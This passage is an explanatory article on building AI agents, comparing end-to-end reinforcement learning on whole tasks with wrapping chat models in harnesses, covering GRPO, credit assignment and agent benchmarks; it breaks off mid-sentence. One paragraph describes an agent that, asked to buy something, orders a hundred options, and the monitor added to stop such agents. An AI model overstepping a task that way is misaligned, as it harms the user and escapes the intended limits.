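# Training AI agents end to end versus wrapping chat models

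## Two ways to turn a language model into an agent

A language model is a program that continues text. An agent, as AI researchers now use the word, is a language model running in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result, and continues until it judges the task done. People build agents in two ways. They can take a model already trained to answer questions in conversation and write a program that carries out its replies as actions. Or they can train the model on tasks such as finding a fact on the web, filling in a form, or repairing a program. They let it attempt thousands of these tasks and adjust it according to whether it succeeds. Researchers and companies disagree about how much the second method adds to the first.

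### What a chat model learns to do

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the output is only ever text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a model trained only on web text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", the model continues with "What is the capital of Germany?", extending the pattern instead of answering.

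Assistant training teaches such a model to answer prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that OpenAI then used for ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses that the model gave to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 without this training, which has 175 billion.

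The important feature of this recipe for agents is its short episodes. The training environment presents one prompt, takes one response, returns one reward and stops. Nearly half the prompts in the reward model's dataset asked for a piece of writing, and most of the rest were questions, brainstorming, chat and similar requests. A fluent explanation of the likely fault in a broken program can earn a high rating even if nobody ran the program. In the strict sense, an assistant-trained model has had this kind of training and no practice at long tasks with tools.

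### One run of the loop

Suppose a small calendar program has a failing test, and its owner wants an agent to find the fault. The software around the model is called the harness (many sources call it a scaffold or wrapper). It first combines standing instructions, a description of the tools (run a command, read a file, edit a file) and the owner's request into one text, which it passes to the model.

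The model writes a line such as `run("pytest")` between markers that set it apart from ordinary prose. Writing the line does not run the command. As Wolfe describes in *Agentic RL*, the closing marker halts generation, and the harness then parses the line, executes the command and appends the output to the text. Here the output shows that the test expected 28 days in February 1900 and got 29. The harness calls the model again on the extended text, and the model writes a call to read the file that contains the function. Its next call edits one line, adding the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. It then runs the tests again, and they pass. Finally, the model writes a sentence telling the owner what was wrong. That sentence contains no tool call, so the harness leaves the loop. Lambert prints the core of such a harness in eight lines of code.

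The full record of the attempt, from the request through the reasoning, calls and outputs to the final result, is a trajectory.

The model decided to run the tests before reading anything, and it chose which file to open, what to change, and whether to check the repair. The harness's developer had already decided which tools exist and how the prompt describes them, whether a command runs at once or waits for a person's approval, how much of a long output reaches the model, and what to cut or summarise when the text exceeds the model's limit. Either the model or the harness can end a run. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model could end a run by declaring the task finished or infeasible, and the harness ended it after a fixed number of steps, 15 in the paper's experiments.

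Seemingly minor choices in a harness can decide whether an agent works. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports that the company's coding agent kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of the top directory. Engineers changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped without any retraining.

A wrapped agent gets its autonomy from a harness around a model that was not trained for the task. When the harness is little more than the loop and a few tools, people call it a thin wrapper.

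### Running the loop during training

End-to-end agentic training moves the same loop into the training process. The developer needs tasks with results that can be checked. For the calendar bug, that means a copy of the code and some tests that the model cannot see. The model makes several attempts, each in its own isolated copy of the machine so that one attempt's edits don't spoil another's. A script scores each finished attempt, say 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Wolfe describes as the most common choice, compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same task.

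In the simplest version, all the steps in a successful trajectory share the credit, and training doesn't single out the useful ones, such as the decision to rerun the tests. Some developers add smaller rewards for progress along the way. As Lambert explains, the update also normally skips text from tools, so the model learns to choose commands but not to predict what a terminal will print.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put the difference from assistant training in two formulas. Training on human preferences maximises

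$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[r(a)],$$

the expected reward $r$ of a single response $a$ from a model $\pi$ with weights $\theta$. Agentic training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory of $T$ steps, $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ (of which the model sees only a part), $a_t$ is the action, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $T = 1$ the second formula collapses into the first. With a larger $T$, an early step can be worth something because of what it leads to: opening the right file earns nothing in itself and pays only through the repair that it makes possible.

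Training an agent end to end is expensive. Wolfe quotes one team that launched 512 containers, or isolated computing environments, in every round of training on software tasks, until the program managing them crashed. Wrapping a chat model requires none of this training infrastructure.

### Five points on a range

Agent designs range from a chat model run inside a script to a model trained extensively on the task, with several designs in between. At least five points on this range are worth distinguishing, ordered from the least to the most behaviour that comes from training.

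1. A human-written graph of steps with a chat model at the nodes. The programmer fixes the order: one call drafts an outline, ordinary code checks it, another call writes the document. Anthropic calls such systems workflows, and keeps the word "agent" for those in which the model directs its own process.
2. A simple loop around a chat model. The model picks the steps, on the strength of its prompt alone. In *ReAct* (2022), an early example, prompted models alternated written reasoning with actions such as looking things up in Wikipedia.
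3. A loop around a model that has learned tool-call formats. Developers usually teach these by SFT on example trajectories, which according to Lambert gives the model basic formatting and tool selection. Gorilla, a model from 2023, learned to call 1,645 programming interfaces. A model at this point writes valid calls, but nobody has rewarded it for finishing a job.
4. A model that has had reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The online survey *Agent Training & Reinforcement Learning* cites SkyRL-Agent, whose developers took an open model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on software issues by reinforcement learning alone. The harness in which people later use such a model may differ from the one in which it practised.
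5. A model that has trained inside the very harness it ships with. Tool names, edit formats and the handling of long histories are then the same in training and in use.

Whole-task training may work better in the harness the model will ship with than in a different one. Anthropic's engineers point out that a program can express a file edit as a list of changed lines or as a rewrite of the whole file. Software can convert one into the other without loss, but some formats are much harder for a model to write. A model trained extensively in one format could plausibly do worse in another. Training can also include parts of the harness other than its tools. The developers of the model GLM-5.2, whom Wolfe quotes, trained on trajectories that had already gone through the harness's summarising step, which cuts one long attempt into several pieces.

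The range orders systems by training, and the complexity of the harness varies separately. A developer can place a heavily trained model in a rigid graph, or build elaborate memory around an untrained one. This makes the word "wrapper" ambiguous in 2026. Ten lines of code around a current frontier model probably do not produce a wrapped agent in the sense above, because the model has already had much of the training. Lambert reports that after reasoning models found a market as coding agents, developers kept increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and several now train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one. *Agent Training & Reinforcement Learning* states that most deployed agents run on models that nobody trained as agents, but its newest examples date from 2025. A clean comparison of the two approaches needs an older model, or an open one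 with a known training history.

### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from three sets of tasks.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are easy for a person to understand but tedious to answer, such as how many patients a certain acne trial enrolled according to a US government website. Each question has one short answer that a script can check, and the hardest require many steps of browsing, reading files and reasoning.

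OSWorld gives the model a real desktop and 369 tasks in browsers, spreadsheets, mail and other programs. The model sees the screen through screenshots or a text description, and controls the desktop by mouse and keyboard. A script specific to each task then inspects the machine, for example to check whether a shop's cookies are gone from the browser.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, selected after professional developers screened out unfair ones. The agent receives the issue and the code, and its patch counts only if it passes tests the agent never saw. These tests check that the patch fixes the fault and that features that worked before still work.

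A score on any of these benchmarks reflects both the model and its harness. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of the same kind of issue, ranged from 2.7% in an early harness to 28.3% in a later one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that o4-mini scored higher on GAIA at its low reasoning setting in one harness (58.2%) than at its high setting in another (55.8%). The public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review them, so its maintainers keep a separate "Bash Only" comparison for judging the models themselves.

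Benchmark scores also go out of date quickly. In 2023, people answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%; two years later, the best entry in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* scored 64.8% on the public part of the set. OSWorld's first results, 12.24% for the best model against 72.36% for people, describe only the models of early 2024. SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the best models well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, which found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later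 wrote that frontier pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

These issues affect comparisons of one model before and after agentic training less than they affect rankings of different models, because anything the model had already memorised contributes to both scores. The comparison can still be skewed if the agentic training included the test problems.

### What is in dispute

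Suppose a wrapped chat model repairs the calendar bug in one attempt out of ten, and after agentic training the same model repairs it in nine out of ten. The training may only have made the model succeed more often at something it could already do, though most users would call that a new ability. Researchers therefore separate a model's capability boundary, the set of problems it can solve at least once given enough attempts, from its reliability, how often it succeeds on a problem inside that boundary. They measure the first with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and the second with pass@1, the chance that a single attempt does.

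Training on whole tasks may extend what a model can do, giving it a kind of autonomy that no thin wrapper reaches, or it may mainly raise reliability. Some developers doubt that such training is needed for either, given a capable general model and a well-made harness. Zhang and colleagues define agentic reinforcement learning as training that "endows" models with planning, tool use and memory, which assumes that it adds new abilities. But a developer could run the whole procedure and end up with a model that only succeeds more often at things it could already do.

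If the gain from training is in reliability, a wrapper can recover some of it by trying repeatedly and keeping an attempt that passes a check. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, the wrapper would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one good repair, and a trustworthy test to recognise it. If the problem is beyond what the model can solve, more attempts in the same wrapper will not help.

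## The view that training on whole tasks reaches what wrapping cannot

Some of the clearest arguments for training on whole tasks come from people who had tried wrapping chat models. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led OpenAI's Deep Research product, made the case in a February 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Deep Research takes a question, spends 5 to 30 minutes searching and reading the web, and writes a report with citations. OpenAI built it by further training o3, then its most advanced reasoning model, on hard browsing and other reasoning tasks, with a browser and a Python interpreter as tools. OpenAI did not script the order in which the model should search, read and write.

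### Three arguments against scripting an agent

Before rejoining OpenAI, Tobin worked at a startup that built agents as graphs of steps, with language models at some of the nodes. Tobin said this was a quick way to build a prototype, but that the agents soon failed in real use because developers could not anticipate every situation and write a branch for it. Fulford made the same point about research, where the next search depends on what the last page contained. For the GAIA question about enrolment in an acne trial, a script might search the registry, open the record and copy the number. But if the registry lists two similar trials, or gives a planned enrolment beside the actual one, the script needs a branch that its programmer may not have written. Fulford did not think anyone could write a program as flexible as what the model learns through training.

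This first argument is stronger against graphs than against thin wrappers. In a simple loop, the model picks every step, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee any branches.

The second argument applies to both. Tobin said that models at the nodes of a graph often decide badly because they learned tasks that only resemble those decisions. A chat model has learned which of several answers people prefer, which is different from deciding whether to open a fourth source or start writing. A model in a simple loop faces a decision like that at every turn. Small weaknesses add up because, as the researcher Will Brown argued in a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, each extra interaction is another chance for a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it completes 20 steps in a row 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them 82% of the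 time.

Tobin's third argument was that in machine learning "you get what you optimize for". A developer might combine a search component tuned to find popular pages with a summariser tuned to write short, fluent text. Both could do well on their own measures while the report omits the figure the user needed. If the developer can score the finished report, training can adjust every decision to raise that score. The argument holds only to the extent that the score captures what the user wants, and Tobin limited it to uses "that you can define a reward function for".

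Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, took the same position a few months later in *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), which objects that hand-written workflows are tied to particular model versions and need frequent manual repair. It also objects to supervised fine-tuning on example trajectories, because good examples of long tasks are hard to produce and go out of date when the tools change. The company's research agent rose from 8.6% to 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and Moonshot attributes almost all of the gain to end-to-end reinforcement learning. The gain measures what training adds to wrapping only if the model had the same tools and loop when it scored 8.6%.

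### Older roots

Tobin also said that people in the field keep expecting to write something cleverer than what the model does, and keep relearning that the model usually ends up with the better solution. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) had drawn a similar lesson from 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in their own understanding of the problem. This helped for a while, but the gains levelled off, and general methods that could use far more computation overtook it. For instance, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game.

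A scripted research agent encodes human knowledge of this kind, so Sutton's history suggests that it will do well early and lose later. That history is less useful for choosing between a trained agent and a thin wrapper, because a ten-line loop contains hardly any human knowledge. Sutton also names learning and search as two methods that keep improving with computation, and a wrapper that makes many attempts and keeps the best one is using search.

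Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is about the choice between AI systems that only give people information and systems that act, not the choice between wrapping and training. Its economic argument is that people slow a process down. If a person's checks take up half the time, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Its second argument is that a system that has learned to choose actions can also choose which data to examine, how long to compute and when to consult outside resources, so it should become better even at answering questions. The economic argument supports wrapped and trained agents equally, but the second argument supports training.

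Branwen calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but "the least bad way to learn how to control something complex". Tobin explained the timing of Deep Research similarly, using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's analogy of learning from unlabelled data as the cake and reinforcement learning as the cherries on top. Tobin said that around 2015 the field was trying to add the cherries before it had a cake. Language models trained on huge amounts of text now provide the cake.

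### From a group of attempts to an update

The training starts with tasks and an environment. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine. Each task was a question with a known answer. The prompt allowed the model to search as often as it wanted but didn't specify when to search. The model searched in the usual loop until it gave an answer or reached its action limit. It earned a reward if its answer exactly matched the reference, with no separate reward for good queries or sound reasoning.

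Under GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. The attempts differ because the program picks each token partly at random. Once every attempt has a reward, the algorithm computes an advantage for each one:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. Suppose a model tries to repair the calendar program eight times, and two of its repairs pass the hidden tests. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, in the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out, is

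$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} \approx 0.433.$$

Each success therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. They also depend on how hard the task is for this model. If seven of the eight attempts had passed, each success would have received +0.38 and the one failure −2.65.

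The algorithm then assigns the advantage of the whole attempt to every token the model wrote in it. It changes the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely in their context and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely. A limit keeps each change small. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates the effect of the common 20% limit. In one update, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2%, while the limit hardly matters for a token already at 90%. The team raised the upper limit to 28% so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens could grow faster. Even so, a useful move that the model rarely makes, such as going back to an abandoned lead, needs many rounds of training to become common.

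The update skips, or masks, text that came from tools, such as search results. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that without the mask, training would push the model to generate retrieved documents itself, when the aim is to teach it when and how to search. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 36.07 across seven question sets with the mask and 34.53 without it, and training was less stable without the mask.

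After the update, the model makes new attempts and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is a lot of work for an agent that operates a desktop. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), each cycle consisted of eight attempts at each of 74 tasks, with up to 50 steps per attempt, or as many as 29,600 steps in total. The attempts ran on 96 environments in parallel.

### Tasks that teach nothing

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. No attempt is better than another, so the task contributes nothing to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these groups silent.

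Hard tasks produce silent groups most of the time. A model that solves a task once in 100 attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group 92% of the time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives how many attempts a model needs, on average, before it has at least one success and one failure to compare:

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The answer is 3 attempts when $p$ is one half, and about 100 when $p$ is one in 100. When $p$ is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

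Developers therefore choose tasks to suit the model. The *DAPO* team discarded groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed, and sampled more tasks until the batch was full. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* describes a model with 7 billion parameters that failed to improve on a large set of problems, its average reward staying near zero. Training worked after the researchers had the model try each problem eight times, removed those it always or never solved, and adjusted the mix of difficulty among the rest. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that discarding groups with identical results removes the hardest problems and concentrates training on those of middling difficulty. Its method makes more attempts at hard problems instead.

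If training rewards only the final result, it can reach what wrapping cannot only when the model already succeeds occasionally in the environment. Those first successes have to come from the model's earlier training, from imitating example trajectories, or from easier versions of the task. The dispute about the capability boundary is over whether many rounds of such training can then enable a model to solve problems it could never have solved before.

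### Which step deserves the credit

A single score at the end of each attempt can teach a model about individual steps because training compares the attempts. Suppose all eight attempts at the calendar bug began by listing the files, but only the two successful attempts and one of the failures reran the tests after editing. Listing the files receives all eight advantages, which add up to zero. Rerunning the tests receives two advantages of +1.73 and one of −0.58, about +2.9 in total. Leaving aside differences in length and context, the update makes the model more likely to rerun the tests and no more or less likely to list the files.

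Training also rewards coincidences. A pointless command that appeared in the two successes and nowhere else would receive about +3.5, more than the useful one. Only further attempts can correct the mistake, and a longer task allows more such coincidences. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Chenchen Zhang's survey of the subject, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), puts agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup for SWE-bench issues, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call on turn 3 ruins an attempt, dozens of sensible actions after it receive the same penalty.

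Errors in assigning credit are sometimes consistently biased in one direction. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses training runs in which failed attempts contained more tool-related text per turn than successful ones. The total credit for using tools could then become negative, which makes the model less likely to use them. Failed calls also lead to retries, and a successful retry is still penalized if the whole attempt fails. Training on outcomes can therefore discourage the recovery from errors that some expect it to teach. The paper's proposed correction sustained tool use in models of several sizes and families, so the fault seems to lie in how credit is distributed rather than in training on whole tasks.

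Several remedies give credit to smaller units than the whole attempt. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes a score for the attempt with a score for each step. The mix at each step depends on how improbable the model itself estimated its response to be. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this method had a higher average success rate on simulated household and shopping tasks than the methods it was compared with. A more direct test is to return the environment to its exact state before a step, take a different action, and compare the outcomes. Chenchen Zhang proves that such a comparison can isolate the step's effect, whereas the text of a trajectory alone may not be enough to tell whether the step helped or hurt. But the comparison requires restoring the whole machine and doing extra runs. The survey lists 56 papers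 with methods for assigning credit, published between January 2024 and July 2026, and the field has not settled on one method.

### What trial and error can teach

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* states that the model learned through this training to plan a search in several steps, to backtrack, and to react to what it found. For example, a prompt can instruct a model to keep searching until it has enough evidence, but the model then applies whatever sense of "enough" it already had. During training, attempts that stop too early tend to end in wrong answers and receive negative advantages, while attempts that check one more source do better. Over thousands of tasks, the model learns when to stop from what has worked. Backtracking can improve in the same way. Jin and colleagues note that reasoning models had already learned to check and correct their work within a single long response,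 from rewards for the final answer alone. Training on whole tasks extends this practice to dead ends outside the model's reasoning, such as a website that doesn't have the answer.

Developers can also train a model to finish tasks in fewer steps by rewarding shorter solutions more. Moonshot AI multiplies the reward for step $i$ of a correct attempt with $T$ steps by $\gamma^{T-i}$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.95, the first step of a correct attempt would receive 63% of the full reward if the attempt took 10 steps, but only 23% if it took 30. Using fewer steps need not reduce accuracy. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, agents that made fewer and more deliberate tool calls were more accurate than agents that called tools often.

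OpenAI used a similar approach in 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which combined Deep Research with Operator, the company's agent for using websites. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Casey Chu of OpenAI explained that the team gave the model all the tools without really telling it when to use each one. The team rewarded the model for completing hard tasks correctly and efficiently. When asked to find and book a restaurant, it typically reads about the options in a fast text browser, then switches to a visual browser to see photographs and check the booking calendar. Tobin also claims, according to TWIML AI's *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025), that models trained this way recover more easily from failures partway through a task.

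These are developers describing their own products, and Fulford and Tobin did not compare theirs with plain o3 running in the same loop under a carefully written prompt. Jin and colleagues compared their trained models with wrapped ones that used the same search engine. Training raised average results by 41% for the larger model and 20% for the smaller, relative to methods that fetched passages for an untrained model. This supports the view for small models of the 2024 generation, but it is much weaker evidence about a frontier model of late 2026, which may already know when to search again without being trained for a particular product.

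### What its holders concede

Fulford and Tobin did not want to train everything. Fulford said a graph of steps makes a lot of sense for a specific, quite predictable workflow, and training is useful when a task has many edge cases or needs flexibility. Tobin would have developers enforce hard rules, such as never touching a certain database, in ordinary code rather than in the model. Training only makes an action less likely, while a permission check in the harness blocks it every time.

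The work on ChatGPT agent showed that rewarding an agent for finishing a task is not enough, because the agent can do harm along the way. Fulford gave the example of an agent that is asked to buy something and orders a hundred different options to make sure the user is satisfied. The team added safety training and a separate monitor that watches the agent and stops it if anything looks suspicious. So even a product whose makers strongly favour end-to-end training depends on software around the model.

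Additions to the harness can also raise a trained agent's score. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* presents ASearcher, an open agent trained with only basic search tools, which scored 58.1 on GAIA. Its developers then raised the score to 71.8 without further training by adding a summarising tool that relied on another model and combining the answers from 16 parallel attempts.

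Tobin also attributed much of Deep Research's success to its data, and said data quality is probably the biggest factor in how good a model turns out. A company that copies the algorithm without comparable training tasks should not expect comparable results.

The last concession concerns o3, the underlying model. Asked how much of the product's quality came from web access and how much from reasoning, Fulford said both contributed, and that a lot of the ability to analyse information came from the model. The project also began as a wrapper. Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, a summary of a later talk, reports that the team built its first demonstration by prompting existing models, and trained new ones only after the idea had won support inside the company. Fulford also said in that talk that o3 is good at searching because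 OpenAI trained it with the tools and browsing data the team had developed for Deep Research. A developer who puts a thin wrapper around o3 is therefore using some of the agentic training that wrapping was meant to avoid.

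## The view that a capable model needs only a good program around it

Many developers would have kept Deep Research as it began, a prompted model inside a program. In their view, a large language model has already been trained on countless accounts of people fixing software, searching archives and filling in forms. When it fails as an agent, the cause is often a missing tool, lost notes or too few steps. A programmer can fix any of these without changing the model's weights, and can move the program to a better model on the day it comes out. End-to-end training is expensive and improves only the model that was trained.

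### ReAct and AutoGPT

*ReAct* was an early success for this view. It used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights, and put one or two worked examples in the prompt. One test was ALFWorld, a text game with simulated household tasks such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. The prompted model completed 71% of the games with the best of six prompts and 57% on average. An agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task completed 37%. In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, the prompted model bought an item that met every requirement 40% of the time. An agent trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning did so 28.7% of the time, and human experts 59.6%.

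Those comparisons don't separate the effect of the method from the effect of model size, because the trained agents were far smaller than PaLM. *ReAct* also mentions a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that did much better than the 37% agent after fine-tuning on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks. *ReAct* excludes it from the comparison because it was trained on all the task types together.

The prompted loop was also prone to getting stuck. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles, PaLM often kept repeating its previous thought and action. Two years later, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the ALFWorld gains to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task being tested, rather than to alternating reasoning with action. Even using synonyms in the examples could upset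 the results. If a prompt has to contain a near copy of the task, it is of little use for unfamiliar tasks.

AutoGPT, released in spring 2023, dropped the worked examples and was meant to pursue any goal a user typed in. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program prompted GPT-4 to break the goal into subtasks, order them, store them in memory and carry them out, with access to the internet. In April 2023, AutoGPT was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

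It did not become reliable, most likely because of the model's limits. GPT-4 could write a sensible list of subtasks, but a long job also requires noticing when a subtask has failed and changing the plan. Davidson and colleagues cite tests, from the same year, of four agent designs built around language models. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as searching a file system for a password, but none could do the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

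### Gains expressed as training compute

Even so, programs like these raised scores on many benchmarks, and Davidson and colleagues looked for a common unit for the gains. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a trivia test are hard to compare. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's original training compute to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute $C$ reaches some score with the help of a technique, and a plain model would need compute $C'$ to reach it, the gain is

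$$\frac{C'}{C}.$$

One example is LATS, a harness that has the model try several actions, test the code it has written, reflect on failures and continue from the most promising branch. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 inside LATS outperformed GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. GPT-4 had taken roughly 10 times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS also takes more compute to run. It explores up to 8 levels with 5 options at each and calls the model twice for every option, so it can use up to 80 times the compute of a single answer.

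Expressing an improvement as an equivalent increase in compute can also produce unreliable figures. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points, which suggests that ten times the compute adds 15 points. LATS beat the ReAct loop by 39 points, which converts to $10^{39/15}$, or about 400 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because it is based on a line through only two data points.

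Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5. Some of those techniques are prompts or programs, but others involve training:

| Technique | One-time training, as a share of the original | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | none | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | none | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
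| LATS | none | over 10 on HumanEval | about 80 times |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | about 0.1% | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |
| WebGPT (web browser) | about 0.01% | over 13 on answering questions | unchanged |

The first three rows support wrapping, though it adds a cost that the user pays on every run. The last two support the opposing view at least as well as they support wrapping. OpenAI made WebGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on recordings of people using a browser, and this tiny amount of training on tool use brought a large improvement.

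The measure also fails for many of the agents that matter most here. A plain model cannot browse the web or run a program, no matter how much compute was used to train it, so there is no $C'$ to calculate. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one harness with another instead, and the later studies did this.

### The same model at 33%, 49% and 62%

By late 2024 some developers were arguing for much simpler programs than AutoGPT or LATS. In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic reported that the customers with the most successful agents had used "simple, composable patterns" without complex frameworks. *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) describes the company's own, similarly simple coding agent, which had one prompt, a command line and a tool for editing files. The program ran the model in a loop until the model stopped on its own or its text passed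 200,000 tokens. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 49% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified this way, and the previous record was 45%.

The engineers kept the program small but took great care over the tools. They tested the tool descriptions to find out how a model might misread them. The editing tool replaced a passage only if it found exactly one match, and otherwise returned an error message so that the model could try again. A later harness, mini-SWE-agent, was simpler still. It was about 100 lines of Python and gave the model only a command line.

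Small differences between simple harnesses can still matter a lot. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models in a plain loop with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified in this loop, while the best public leaderboard entry known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2%. The paper calls the first setup low elicitation and the second high elicitation, where elicitation means the effort people put into getting the best out of a model.

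Anthropic's 49% falls between these figures, and it came from a harness about as simple as the one that produced 33%. A probable cause of the difference is that Pimpale and colleagues stopped every run at 50 messages, whereas Anthropic found that many successful runs took hundreds of turns. More than half of the gap between the two earlier figures may therefore come from letting the model keep working, which doesn't require a cleverly designed harness.

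Harnesses can score higher by using more computation. CodeMonkeys, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, resolved 57.4% of the benchmark's issues with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a total cost of about $2,300. It generated many candidate repairs for each issue and chose among them with the help of tests that the model wrote. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the top leaderboard systems also tend to include knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and for writing a test. A leaderboard's best score is the best of many teams' efforts, which makes harnesses look somewhat better than they are.

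The gap between the two harnesses is still large. In the simple loop, upgrading Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the June 2024 version to the October 2024 version added only 6 percentage points. Going from GPT-3.5 (5%) to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (34%) added 29, as much as the gap between the harnesses.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the gap between models in a simple loop and the best systems would persist, with scores of 54% and 87% in January 2026. The forecast for the best systems was about right, as Codesota's *SWE-bench* page lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% by April 2026. The forecast for simple loops was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 70.9% in mini-SWE-agent, and a procedure for comparing and refining many attempts raised that only to 77.6%. Memorised problems may have inflated all these later scores. Still, a better model in a hundred-line loop had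 overtaken the most elaborate harness of a year earlier, which supports the use of thin wrappers and weakens the claim that harnesses drove the progress.

### Harness against model

Evidence from a single model and benchmark may not generalise. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models on eight benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks have a specialist harness, and many models ran in both the specialist harness and a generalist one, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

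They asked how much of the variation in scores the harness accounts for once price is held constant. They first converted each accuracy $p$ into

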